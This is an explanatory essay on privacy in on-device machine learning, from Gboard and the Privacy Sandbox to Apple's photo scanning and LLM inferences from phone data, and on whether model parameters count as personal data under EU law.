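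These methods may not have been enough. In 2025 Apple still had a policy of not training its foundation models, the large general models behind these features, on users' private data or interactions. According to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026), the company began asking users to opt in to such training with iOS 27, because it needed customer data to make Siri's AI work well. If that is right, Apple could learn from noisy totals what people wrote about, but it still needed examples of how they talk to an assistant.

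### New words

Google has tried three ways of finding words missing from Gboard's dictionary, and the changes between them follow the arithmetic of the million phones. In *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), Google researchers trained a model across phones to spell unfamiliar words, then had it generate some, which they called "daydreamed" words. They acknowledged that such a model might memorise private information.

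The next method, described in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, builds words one letter at a time. If the server already knows that many words begin with "COV", a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" contributes only "COVI". Each phone helps with just one letter position and adds noise to its answer. Under Google's settings, a local epsilon of 10 meant that the phone sent a list of 46 possible beginnings out of about a million, and the real one was on the list about half the time. A server that kept one phone's list could therefore learn a lot about a rare word.

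In trials on uncommon words that were already in the dictionary, Google's engineers found that lowering epsilon as far as 10 reduced accuracy only slightly, so they chose 10 for the real search. The search covered words that 15 million users typed in American English over 60 days. A word contributed fewer than 45 times had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting onto the final list. The list's epsilon of 0.315 applies to a single contributed word, but each phone could contribute up to 60, so the protection for a whole person was weaker.

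The words on the list accounted for 16.8 per cent of all the unknown words that people typed. They included "afternoonish", "dragonborn", "srry" and "yayyy", lower-case names such as "georgetown", and Spanish words such as "quede" and "tiene". Google was looking for vocabulary to improve spelling, but the list also shows that many people who type on American English keyboards write Spanish. Although this discovery is harmless and presumably did not surprise Google, it is a fact about a linguistic minority that Google could learn without any of those people revealing anything individually.

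The remaining 83 per cent of unknown words stayed hidden, and English was the easy case. According to InfoQ (2025), a software news site, the older method needed weeks to process updates, particularly for languages with fewer users. Its replacement, which Van Overveldt and Ramage announced in 2025, took two days to find the missing Indonesian words. It adds the noise once, inside a trusted execution environment, and Google uses it to find new words in more than 900 languages. Making small groups visible is a benefit here, because people who write in a less common language get a keyboard that recognises their words.

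### How people use AI

Operators now also want to know how people use the AI features on their phones and whether those features work. Gascón and Raykova give the example of SafetyCore, an Android service whose classifiers run on the phone to protect users from unwanted content. Google's engineers can't see the content that sets off an alert, so they plan to use totals to measure how often the alerts are correct and adjust the classifiers accordingly. Totals could also show whether a translation model mistranslates new slang in one region, or whether people ignore suggested replies because the replies are socially awkward.

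Google's analysis of transcripts from Recorder, its app for transcribing speech on Pixel phones, goes further, because a language model processes the transcripts before the system releases noisy counts of topics. Google can see, for example, how the app's users divide between notes to self, reminders and business meetings. Only users who have turned on "Improve for everyone" contribute transcripts. The model is small, with about four billion parameters, and *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system handles up to about 100,000 inputs in one batch.

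Older systems could count only things that a phone had already sorted into categories, such as emojis or clicks. With a language model to process the text, an operator can count the answers to almost any question about what people said. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest "is the user frustrated?", which a developer might ask in order to improve a product. The same method could count users who sounded depressed or who criticised the government, and the noise would protect each speaker equally well in every case.

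Each speaker's protection also depends on the phones' upload schedule. Lagzdin and Ramage give the guarantee as ε = 1 per user. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so a guarantee for a whole person over a week requires phones to upload on a matching schedule. They plan to have the server group uploads by person instead, using an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload.

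An analyst who chooses the categories can find only what she thought to look for. Google's researchers have also built a tool, *Urania* (2025), that finds the categories itself, and tested it on public collections of chatbot conversations. As Knop and Liu (2025) describe in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, the program turns each conversation into an embedding and groups similar ones, adding noise to the grouping. It then counts keywords within each group, adds noise again, and keeps only the words that many conversations share. Finally, a language model writes a summary of each group from those keywords, without seeing any conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of leaks from AI-written summaries, explains that both steps need noise because a single unusual conversation could otherwise shift the centre of a group or change its summary.

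With a smaller epsilon, the program produced fewer and vaguer groups and covered fewer topics, which is another form of the problem of the invisible 200. In one comparison, AI judges preferred the private summaries to those made without noise up to 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because common keywords make tidier summaries. This should reassure a company that wants a readable report, but it would not help users whose unusual problem had dropped out of it. An attack that tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against the private version and 0.58 against the version without noise, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The noise helped, but this attack was weak even without it.

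Urania was tested on conversations that people had already made public, not on data held on phones. But Cheu and colleagues list private grouping of this kind among the abilities they want to add to the system that analyses data from devices. An operator could then discover habits among its users that it didn't know existed.

Outsiders can see only part of what the operator asks of the data. In the Recorder system, the policy in the public log fixes how the program adds noise, but it doesn't include the prompt that tells the language model what to look for. Cheu and colleagues leave such details out on purpose, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the prompt is, and Lagzdin and Ramage count it as an advantage that developers can change the prompt often. Google has published the configuration it uses for Recorder, but the log that proves the counts are noisy would not, on its own,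 show that Google had switched from counting business meetings to counting something else.

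## How the results are used on the same devices

An operator can't work out which owners to approach from an overall figure, such as the finding that 3 per cent of owners gamble late at night. But if the operator has trained a model across many phones to recognise late-night gamblers, and a casino pays to reach them, the model can pick them out on their own phones without the operator learning who they are.

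1. The operator sends the finished model to every phone, including Anna's, which took no part in the training.
2. Anna's phone feeds the model facts about her. The model starts at −3, adds 2 because she opens sports apps after 11 p.m., and adds 1.5 because she checks her bank balance several times a night. The total is 0.5, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−0.5) turns this into a probability of 62 per cent.
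3. The operator has set a cut-off of 50 per cent, so the phone shows Anna an advertisement for the casino.
4. The phone deletes the score, keeps it, or reports it.

If the phone deletes the score, the operator never receives a profile of Anna, but she has still been profiled and a casino has reached her at a bad moment. The phones can also record which advertisements their owners tap and send back noisy totals, which the operator can use to make the next round of advertisements more persuasive. Real systems differ mostly in who receives the result at the end, which may be the owner, an advertiser or the authorities.

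### Advertising inside the browser

Advertising companies usually track people across websites with third-party cookies, small files that a company's code stores in the browser when someone visits another firm's site. The company recognises the browser when it finds its file again on the next site. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let its Chrome browser do the profiling itself and release only limited or noisy information.

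Google tested an early version, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), in 2021. Despite the name, the trial involved no federated learning. Chrome turned each person's recent browsing into a number and grouped people with similar histories into cohorts of thousands. Any site could ask for the cohort number and use it to choose an advertisement.

Bennett Cyphers of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the cohort number would help the companies it was supposed to restrain. A tracker trying to recognise one browser by its settings would have to distinguish it from only a few thousand others instead of hundreds of millions. A shop that already knew a customer's name could add her cohort to its file on her. Cohorts built from browsing would also tend to reflect race, income or health, so advertisers could use them to exclude people or prey on them.

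Google replaced FLoC with Topics in 2022. Each week Chrome matched the sites a person had visited to a public list of about 470 interests, such as fitness or travel, and kept the top five. Google left sensitive categories such as race off the list. When a page requested an advertisement, Chrome gave the advertising company up to three topics, one from each of the past three weeks. Chrome drew each topic at random from that week's five, but 5 per cent of the time it substituted a random topic from the whole list.

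The randomness made it harder to link a person's visits to different sites, but this protection weakened over time. If someone's top five topics stayed the same for ten weeks, a site that received one of them each week would collect between four and five of them on average, and a second site would collect nearly the same ones. There are more than 180 billion ways to choose five topics from 470, so an unusual combination could identify a person. Real interests overlap and change, which makes the match less certain. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that linked or re-identified users probabilistically.

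A third tool, Protected Audience, moved the auction for advertising space onto the device. Suppose Ben looks at hiking boots and leaves without buying. The shop's code has Chrome add him to a "hiking boots" group, and Chrome stores the membership on his computer. When he later opens a news site, Chrome runs an auction among the groups he belongs to and shows the winning ad, perhaps for the same boots. In principle, the news site doesn't learn that he wanted boots, and the shop doesn't learn what he reads. But researchers found ways to leak information from the auctions, and Grib and colleagues report that Google's own domains started the vast majority of the auctions.

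Even a flawless auction would reveal some information. If the casino's advertisement appears only to people whose phones scored them as gamblers, anyone who taps it reveals that score to the casino. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) proves that no useful advertising system can be perfectly private. Onlookers can also learn about a person from the advertisements that person is shown. Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed* describes a study in which a language model inferred people's private attributes from the advertisements they had been shown.

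A company can also link what a device infers about its user to an identity the company already holds. In its own tests, Google combined Topics with information about the page and with identifiers that publishers assign to their readers. Storing a topic with an identifier gives a company an ordinary user profile again.

### Measuring whether the advertisement worked

The casino also wants to measure whether its advertisement brought in customers, a process the industry calls attribution. McGuigan, Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Private attributes*, analysed 18 documents in which Google, Apple, and Meta with its partner Mozilla described private ways to do this. In Apple's version for websites, the browser stores a click for up to a week and checks whether a purchase follows. It then waits 24 to 48 hours before sending a report that doesn't name the user.

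McGuigan and colleagues found that the companies mostly treated privacy as anonymity, limits on who can see a person's data, and the prevention of tracking by third parties. Apple used the word "tracking" for other companies following people between apps, and required those companies to ask permission. It called its own system "measurement" and exempted it from that rule. Meta first promised to collect less data, then promised instead to limit how much it released.

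Advertisers used to pay for an audience's attention, and attribution now also lets them measure whether the audience buys. McGuigan and colleagues argue that the companies never explain why advertisers are entitled to this information, and that hiding people's names does not supply a reason. This is their main objection, and it would remain even if all the cryptography worked.

They also describe a possible loophole in which an advertiser runs a separate campaign for each narrow combination of age, place and interest, then reads the results by campaign. If a combination is narrow enough, the campaign number almost identifies a person.

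An analysis of company documents shows how firms justify themselves, but not how often the loophole works or whom it hurts. McGuigan and colleagues accept that the new systems improve on the old ones. Their argument about entitlement is persuasive, but someone who doesn't mind advertisers learning what sells may be satisfied with the anonymity.

### Why Google gave up

The Privacy Sandbox depended on Google removing third-party cookies from Chrome, and in 2024 Google decided to keep them. Advertising companies then had little reason to adopt a weaker substitute. On 17 October 2025, Chavez (2025), Google's vice president for the project, announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire most of it, citing low adoption. The retired technologies included Topics, Protected Audience, Google's attribution tool and On-Device Personalization. According to AdExchanger,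 a trade publication, the UK's competition regulator released Google from its commitments about the project at the same time.

Since Google's decision on cookies, sites had asked Chrome to add people to interest groups almost 100 times less often, and virtually none of the remaining auctions had a winner, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the Chrome developers' notice on Protected Audience. In June 2026 the auctions still ran on 1.1 per cent of page loads, and Topics on 4.9 per cent. Google had planned to remove both in Chrome 150, but its release notes for a later version, *Chrome 153*, still list Protected Audience as due for removal.

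Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months. They found that use of the tools had been falling before the announcement and that some sites called them without the visitor's consent. Three quarters of the websites still used third-party cookies. Critics of Topics had good arguments, but its failure left people with a system that exposes far more of their browsing to far more companies.

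Android Authority recalled that the EFF had called the project's name "deceiving" because one company would do the tracking instead of many. Google has since turned to data it already holds on its servers. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* that in October 2026 Google made an exception to its promise to keep Gmail and Photos out of advertising. The exception covers people who connect those services to Google's AI search, and opting out limits a feature called Personal Intelligence. In *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, Sattelberg (2026) also tied the change to this feature. On-device profiling therefore did not become the normal way to target advertisements, at least at Google, which had put the most work into it.

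### Scanning photographs and messages

Unlike advertising, scanning for illegal material can't work without reporting people, because its purpose is to find those who have it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service.

Child-protection organisations would supply digital fingerprints of known images, and these would still match resized copies. Apple would put a scrambled list of the fingerprints on every iPhone. When the owner uploaded a photograph, the phone would compute its fingerprint and attach an encrypted "voucher", but could not determine whether the photograph matched. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photographs only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then look at the images and report the account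 to the US clearing house for such cases.

The threshold relied on secret sharing, the method that secure aggregation uses to rebuild the masks of phones that drop out. Suppose the threshold were two and the key that opens the vouchers were 7. The phone could choose a random line that starts at 7 when x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and hide one point on the line in each matching voucher. The point (1, 10) alone doesn't reveal where the line starts, because a line through it could start at any value. Once the server also has (2, 13), it can draw the line through both points and find the 7. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

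Apple wanted the threshold because fingerprints sometimes match by accident. If one innocent photograph in a million matched, about 1 per cent of people with 10,000 photographs would have at least one false match. The chance that any of them would reach the threshold of 30 is negligible if the errors are independent. But someone could deliberately make harmless-looking pictures that match and send them to a victim. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted Apple's fingerprinting program from an iPhone and produced false matches.

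Apple could argue that its design was more private than the usual practice of scanning everyone's files on a company's servers. It would have let Apple look for abuse images without seeing ordinary family photographs, and the children in the abuse images have a strong interest in stopping their circulation. The critics' most serious objection was that the phone's owner couldn't read the list of image fingerprints. If a government made Apple add a protest leaflet to the list, the same program could find the people who had saved it. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in different countries.

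Under Apple's settings, one match would have revealed nothing, but a company can change the settings. If the threshold were one match and the list contained only one leaflet, a single "yes" from a phone would expose its owner. Most defences against reconstruction aim to stop an operator from recovering the data on a phone. A "yes" reveals almost nothing about the other 10,000 photographs, but the police could still use it to decide whom to visit. Differential privacy can't fix this, because noise strong enough to hide one person's answer would make the report useless.

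Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after more than 90 civil society groups asked it to stop, and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's stored files would create new openings for thieves and could lead to searches for other kinds of content, much the same argument the critics had made two years earlier.

European lawmakers have argued over a broader version, which the European Commission proposed in May 2022. The regulation would let authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse, including images not already identified, and for adults grooming children. End-to-end encryption hides messages from the service that carries them, so services that use it would in practice have to run the search on people's phones.

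A list of known images cannot identify a new image or a grooming conversation, so detecting these depends on a model's predictions. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, of which 10,000 are illegal, and its model catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand. It would flag 9,000 illegal messages and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A threshold like Apple's would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss anyone who sent only a few illegal messages.

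In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that encrypted messages should be exempt and that orders should target suspects. The member states' governments could not agree until November 2025, when they settled on a text without compulsory scanning. This text would make permanent a temporary exemption that let services scan voluntarily, and would require the Commission to consider later whether compulsory scanning was needed. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a common law.

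### What a model can infer from a phone

A language model can also infer a good deal from a phone's ordinary contents, with no list to match against. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called Priva-See to find out how much. They paid 465 people in the United States 15 dollars each to install it and let it read their contacts, calendar, location and photographs. The app took at most ten photographs, preferring screenshots, favourites and folders with names such as "private". It uploaded the data to a university computing cluster rather than analysing them on the phone. There, openly available models drew conclusions about each person and chose five to show them.

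About a quarter of the conclusions concerned where people lived or spent time, 17 per cent their finances and 8.5 per cent medical conditions. Others covered religion, politics and sexual orientation. The models inferred from a calendar entry celebrating two months on a drug that one person was taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They inferred from an ultrasound appointment that another person's sister-in-law, who had not given consent, was pregnant.

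Participants rated 49 per cent of the conclusions accurate and another 17 per cent somewhat accurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that data brokers got people's age and gender right about 24 per cent of the time, but the comparison is loose because Priva-See selected what to infer. Some guesses applied facts about a group to one person, with mixed results. The models correctly inferred that one person belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from the number of members living nearby. A third of the errors that participants explained came from wrong assumptions about income, and a typical cause was that the person lived in a well-off area.

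After seeing the results, people were less comfortable giving a social media app each of the four kinds of data. The drop was largest for photographs, where the odds of a higher comfort rating fell by about two thirds for a typical participant. For contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start, the odds fell by about 40 per cent. Just over half said they would change how they granted permissions, 28 per cent said they would not, and thirteen people became more willing to share. Nobody checked what participants did afterwards, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

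Unexpectedly, people were comfortable with 66 per cent of the accurate conclusions but only 27 per cent of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some feared what might happen if others believed a false claim. One participant whose income the models had overestimated worried about the tax authorities and burglars. People who disliked an accurate conclusion usually did so because the subject was sensitive.

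Radway and colleagues modelled what an app could infer and did not catch any company doing it. They think a large company could do better, since they used only ten photographs and eight graphics processors. They also note that an app could run the language model on the phone. It could then upload only a conclusion, such as "pregnant", and still truthfully promise that photographs never leave the device. According to Radway and colleagues, Apple's rules for developers who use its on-device language model do not explicitly forbid this.

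### Whom the software works for

The same abilities can serve the owner. Google offers a Pixel phone feature that uses a model to check calls for signs of fraud, such as a caller who claims to be from the bank and asks for an urgent transfer. If it finds them, the phone warns the owner. Google says that the audio stays on the phone, and the feature is off by default. Few people would want a company's staff to listen to their calls, so local processing makes this protection acceptable to many who would otherwise refuse it.

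When Google demonstrated fraud detection for phone calls in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that it prepared the way for scanning on every device. Her reason was that a model that detects fraud could also detect other things, and an update could technically make that change. But the warning goes only to the person it is meant to help, who can hang up or ignore it. A false alarm would worry that person briefly, whereas a false report to the police could do them much more harm.

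Apple's 2021 announcement included both kinds of software. Alongside the photo matching, Apple planned a feature that would detect nudity in pictures sent to or from children, blur the picture and warn the child. It would also have alerted the parents of children under 13. Critics feared that these alerts could endanger children whose parents were abusive or hostile to gay children, and Apple removed them before releasing the feature in December 2021. In the released version, the phone warned the child and told nobody else.

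The table compares the software on these points.

| Software | What the phone works out | Who receives the result | How the owner can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud warnings during calls | Whether the caller sounds like a fraudster | The owner | Leave it off |
| Topics | The owner's interests | Advertising companies | Turn it off in Chrome's settings |
| Apple's planned photo matching | Whether photographs match a list | Apple, after about 30 matches | Stop using iCloud Photos |
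| An app like Priva-See with a local model | Health, money, beliefs | The app's maker | Refuse it access to the data |

Some software serves both the phone's owner and a company. Ben may like seeing the boots advertised again, and the advertisement certainly benefits the shop. One test is whether the software would still run if it were bad for the owner. People would stop using a fraud warning that annoyed everyone, but a casino would keep paying for an advertisement that reached people who couldn't afford to gamble.

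A phone can also enforce another company's restrictions on its owner. Veale points out that sealed hardware in an iPhone stops the owner from taking a screenshot while she watches Netflix. The same kind of hardware protects her fingerprint and banking apps. It is designed to resist examination, so she can't check whether it is protecting her data or enforcing someone else's restrictions.

Users can check some of this themselves. If a feature works in flight mode, its model runs on the phone, though the phone could store the result and send it later. The settings menu may show whether a feature is on by default and whether "improving" it sends any data back. Apple's App Privacy Report records when an app opens the photo library, but not which photographs it reads. Apple requires apps to explain why they want a user's data, though the explanations tend to describe only the benefits. Android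 doesn't require an explanation.

Apple and Google ask developers in their app stores to declare how they use data, but neither company can verify what happens on a developer's servers. Apple's reviewers spent about 13 minutes on each app, according to Veale. Users of software built into the phone have to rely on the operator's description or on researchers who intercept the software's traffic, as Suliman and colleagues did with Gboard.

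Radway and colleagues suggest using local models to warn owners about what others could infer. A phone could detect a new photograph of a medical bill and offer to hide it, or tell someone about to share her location that the app will probably learn where she lives and works. Phones already have models that could do much of this. The phone's maker would have to want its customers to hesitate before sharing, which is easier for a company that makes its money from phones than for one that makes it from advertising.

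## Whether learned parameters are personal data

When a model on Anna's phone scores her as a likely gambler, the score is information about her, and EU data protection law covers it. The model's learned parameters are a harder case. Nobody would find Anna or anyone else by reading them, but attackers can sometimes extract what a model learned from one person. Regulators disagree about whether this makes the parameters themselves personal data.

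The disagreement concerns both a single phone's update and the finished model. An update comes from one device and goes to one company, while a finished model combines the contributions of thousands or millions of people and reaches anyone with the app. The update can easily be personal data even if the model is not.

### What the label changes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to much of on-device learning whether or not the parameters are personal data. A company that trains a model on personal data needs one of the regulation's six lawful bases, such as the person's consent or the company's own "legitimate interest". This includes training on phones, according to the 2025 guide to federated learning by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency. The regulation applies again when somebody uses the model to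 score a particular person. But *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) points out that people have no data protection rights over the model between training and scoring, while nobody has yet decided how to use it.

People whose data trained a model would gain some rights if its parameters were personal data. Veale and colleagues doubt that anyone could demand a copy of a whole model, since this might expose everyone else in the training data. But a company that received a model from another company would have to tell the people in that data where the model came from, and it might have to publish the source if it couldn't contact them.

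A person could also ask the company to erase her data. The company would then have to retrain the model without her data or amend the parameters directly, and methods for doing that were barely developed in 2018. Erasing one person's data would usually change the model little, because a good model doesn't depend on any one person's data, though a large group who asked together might change it more. A person could also exercise her right to object. Since the parameters mix everyone's data, a single objection could in theory stop the company from using the model, which Veale and colleagues thought disproportionate.

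If learned parameters were personal data, operators that ship models to phones would face heavier duties. Each installation would pass personal data to the phone's owner and need its own lawful basis. If somebody extracted another user's details from the model, its release would probably count as a data breach.

Access and erasure requests raise fewer problems for a model update, since a server that deletes it at once has nothing left to show or erase. If the update is personal data, the operator still needs a lawful basis for receiving it and has to tell the phone's owner about it.

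### The legal test

Information is personal under the GDPR if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under the regulation's preamble, courts should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this test to internet addresses in *Breyer* (2016). A website held its visitors' addresses, but only their internet providers could connect those addresses to names. The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify someone. It also held that a means of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Both sides of the argument about parameters rely on this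 judgment.

### Parameters as coded records

Veale and colleagues start with attacks on trained models. One attack on a face-recognition system rebuilt faces well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the person from a line-up 95 per cent of the time. In another, researchers used a model that chooses doses of a common anticoagulant, along with some demographic details about patients, to work out the patients' genetic markers.

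Under the GDPR, "pseudonymised" data identify people only when combined with other information, but they are still personal data. For example, a hospital might replace its patients' names with codes and keep the list of codes separately. Veale and colleagues argue that a vulnerable model is like the coded records, and the attacker's list of demographic details is like the list of codes. After *Breyer*, the model could count as personal data even if one company held the model and another held the list.

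Veale and colleagues would also treat a model's parameters as personal data if they allow membership inference, which can reveal whether a person's data were used in training but doesn't recover the data. They rely on *Nowak* (2017), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union read "any information" broadly enough to cover trivial and subjective facts.

The law scholar Nadezhda Purtova had argued that the Court reads "relates to" so broadly that even weather data could become personal if a city used them to profile its residents. On that reading, the parameters of any model that affects people might be personal data, whether or not they leak information about the training data. Veale and colleagues took no side on this and based their case only on models that somebody can attack in practice.

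Veale and colleagues were also uneasy about this result, calling it arbitrary to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. People may want to know about a model, or be removed from it, even if it leaks nothing. The flaw would also be hard to prove, because the person most likely to hold the matching list is the one who intends to misuse it.

### Hamburg's contrary view

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state regulator, took the opposite position in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A language model breaks words into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training sets parameters that make "ller" more likely than "he" to follow "Mü", although "he" would complete *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The paper's argument is that these parameters capture a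 pattern in German rather than a fact about any particular Mia Müller.

The CJEU's earlier cases concerned information such as internet addresses, exam scripts and vehicle identification numbers, all of which point to a person or to something that belongs to one. The Hamburg Commissioner argues that tokens and the relationships between them have no such function, so they do not relate to anybody. If that is right, the model does not meet the first half of the legal test for personal data, however good anyone's means of identification are. The Commissioner also argues that the model is unlike an encrypted file, because no key exists that would restore the training text.

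The commissioner also doubts that such attacks are means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, even if they can recover personal details. This is because an attack takes expertise and time, may be illegal in Germany, and produces results that only someone with the training data can confirm.

On this view, storing a language model is not processing personal data, so a company that keeps one on its own server has no data protection duties for storing it. People can exercise their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model inside it. A company that uses a model is not at fault if another company broke the law in training it. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, when it compared models to statistical reports.

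### How the two arguments fare

Hamburg's first argument relies on pieces of text that are too small. Computers store every text as numbers that stand for single letters, and no letter relates to anyone, but a file can still contain a medical record because the order of the letters carries the information. If a model's parameters make one telephone number overwhelmingly likely to follow "Mia Müller", they contain a fact about her, however the model divides up her name. The lack of a perfect key doesn't support Hamburg's conclusion either, since the law protects each person and an attacker needs to recover only one record to harm somebody.

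The argument from effort is better. The paper discusses an attack whose 25 million queries cost only about 200 dollars, and replies that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise and their comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text. That is fair, but an attacker doesn't always need the training data to confirm a result, since anyone can check a telephone number by dialling it. Carlini and colleagues also got more memorised text out of GPT-2 than coincidence can explain. Hamburg's conclusion may still often be correct for a keyboard model with ten million parameters, which has far less room to memorise, but that would be because the risk is small, not because parameters can't be personal data.

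Veale and colleagues' comparison is also a little too strong. A list of codes re-identifies every patient exactly, whereas an attack on a model produces estimates for some of them, and an estimate may not come from the patient's own record. If the right dose depends on a genetic marker, a dosing model helps an attacker guess the marker of any patient, including those who were never in the study. The comparison holds only where the attack does better on people in the training data than on similar people outside it, as Veale and colleagues' definition requires.

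Neither argument exactly fits an update from one phone, though the case for calling it personal data is stronger. Hamburg's argument depends on training turning individual texts into general patterns, but an update from one phone reflects one person's text. In Suliman and Leith's simulations of Gboard, the signs of the parameter changes were enough to list most of the words someone had typed. The operator wouldn't need illegal access or unusual effort, because in plain federated learning the phone sends it the update. If the operator can also tell whose phone sent it, the update would be hard to call anonymous even under Hamburg's argument.

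The EU and Spanish supervisors were more guarded in their guide. They warned against presuming anonymity and asked companies to assess updates and finished models separately. But they also said that reconstructing data from updates is complicated, is likely to recover only a fraction of the data, and may be impossible in most cases. They want the controller to settle the question when designing the system, by asking whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the devices exchange. The guide is not a formal policy position of the European supervisor, so it carries less weight than a decision or an opinion.

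The law firm VISCHER has suggested a position between Hamburg's and Veale's. Its *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the same parameters could be personal data in one application and not in another, depending on what users are likely to type.

### Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe, put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September 2024. The board is made up of the EU's data protection authorities and tries to keep their decisions consistent. The Irish authority told the board that the national authorities had no common position, and the board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

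Ireland had asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that it does not, and that authorities must decide case by case. Some models are personal data by design, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Other models may retain information from the training data "absorbed" in their parameters. Such information can relate to a person even if its form hides the connection, which contradicts Hamburg's argument about tokens.

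A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of obtaining that person's data from the model is insignificant. This covers both extracting personal data directly from the parameters and obtaining them by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. A low average risk isn't enough, so a model that protects nearly everyone but has memorised one unusual person's address would not count as anonymous.

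The test also considers who can access the model. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that is open to the public. Once the operator has installed a keyboard model on phones, it is closer to a public model, since Suliman and Leith extracted Google's from the app. The unfinished versions on the server are closer to an internal model.

The EDPB listed the kinds of evidence that authorities should look for:

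- **Design:** how the company chose and filtered its training data, whether it tried to use less personal data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy.
- **Checks on the design:** audits, code reviews and theoretical analysis that show the company built what it planned.
- **Tests:** attempts to attack the model, including membership inference, reconstruction and getting it to repeat its training text.
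- **Documents:** risk assessments, the advice of the company's data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports on who tested the model and how.

No item on the list is decisive, and a successful test is evidence only that the model resists the attack the company tried. More importantly, the company has to produce the evidence. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the company made its model anonymous, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to show that it obeys the law. But under Hamburg's approach, a company needs no evidence about the parameters.

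The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test results. The debate also continued in Germany after the opinion, and in summer 2025 the federal data protection authority (BfDI) held a consultation on how to handle personal data in AI models in compliance with data protection law.

### When the training was unlawful

Whether learned parameters count as personal data matters most to a company that trained its model without a lawful basis. Authorities can fine the company, order it to delete data, or, if no milder measure is proportionate, order it to erase the model. They may first consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining it.

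The effect of unlawful training on later use of a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the same company keeps using it, an order against the training can also stop the use. If another company has acquired the model, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found the training unlawful. How thorough the authorities expect this check to be depends on the risk. Hamburg's paper holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training, so under its approach a buyer would have no reason to check how the model was trained.

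If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. An authority could still punish the training, but a company that collected updates unlawfully and then produced an anonymous model from them might keep the benefit of what it learned. Yew and colleagues' complaint that privacy techniques let companies avoid legal duties applies here even on the regulators' own reading of the law.

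### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the CJEU decided a case about coded data that bears on Veale and colleagues' comparison. After putting the Spanish bank Banco Popular through resolution, the EU's procedure for failing banks, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, with codes instead of names, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

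The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings. A person's opinion relates to that person by its nature, so its content and purpose need no further analysis. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them, at the time of collection.

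The second finding means that the same parameters can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. Veale and colleagues wrote in 2018 that pseudonymised data "explicitly remain personal data", but under the ruling they may not be personal for a recipient without the key. A company that receives a model and has no realistic way of attacking it could rely on the ruling. Google could rely on it less easily for an update that arrives with the phone's identifiers.

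The third finding may help users of federated learning argue that an operator must explain at the outset what their phones will send and to whom. It fits Google's newer Gboard system less well, because the SRB could read the comments when it collected them, whereas phones now upload encrypted text that Google can't read if the system works. Whether an organisation can owe duties for data it has arranged never to see depends on who counts as a controller.

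### The 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft, take the ruling into account and update advice from 2014. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the text may still change.

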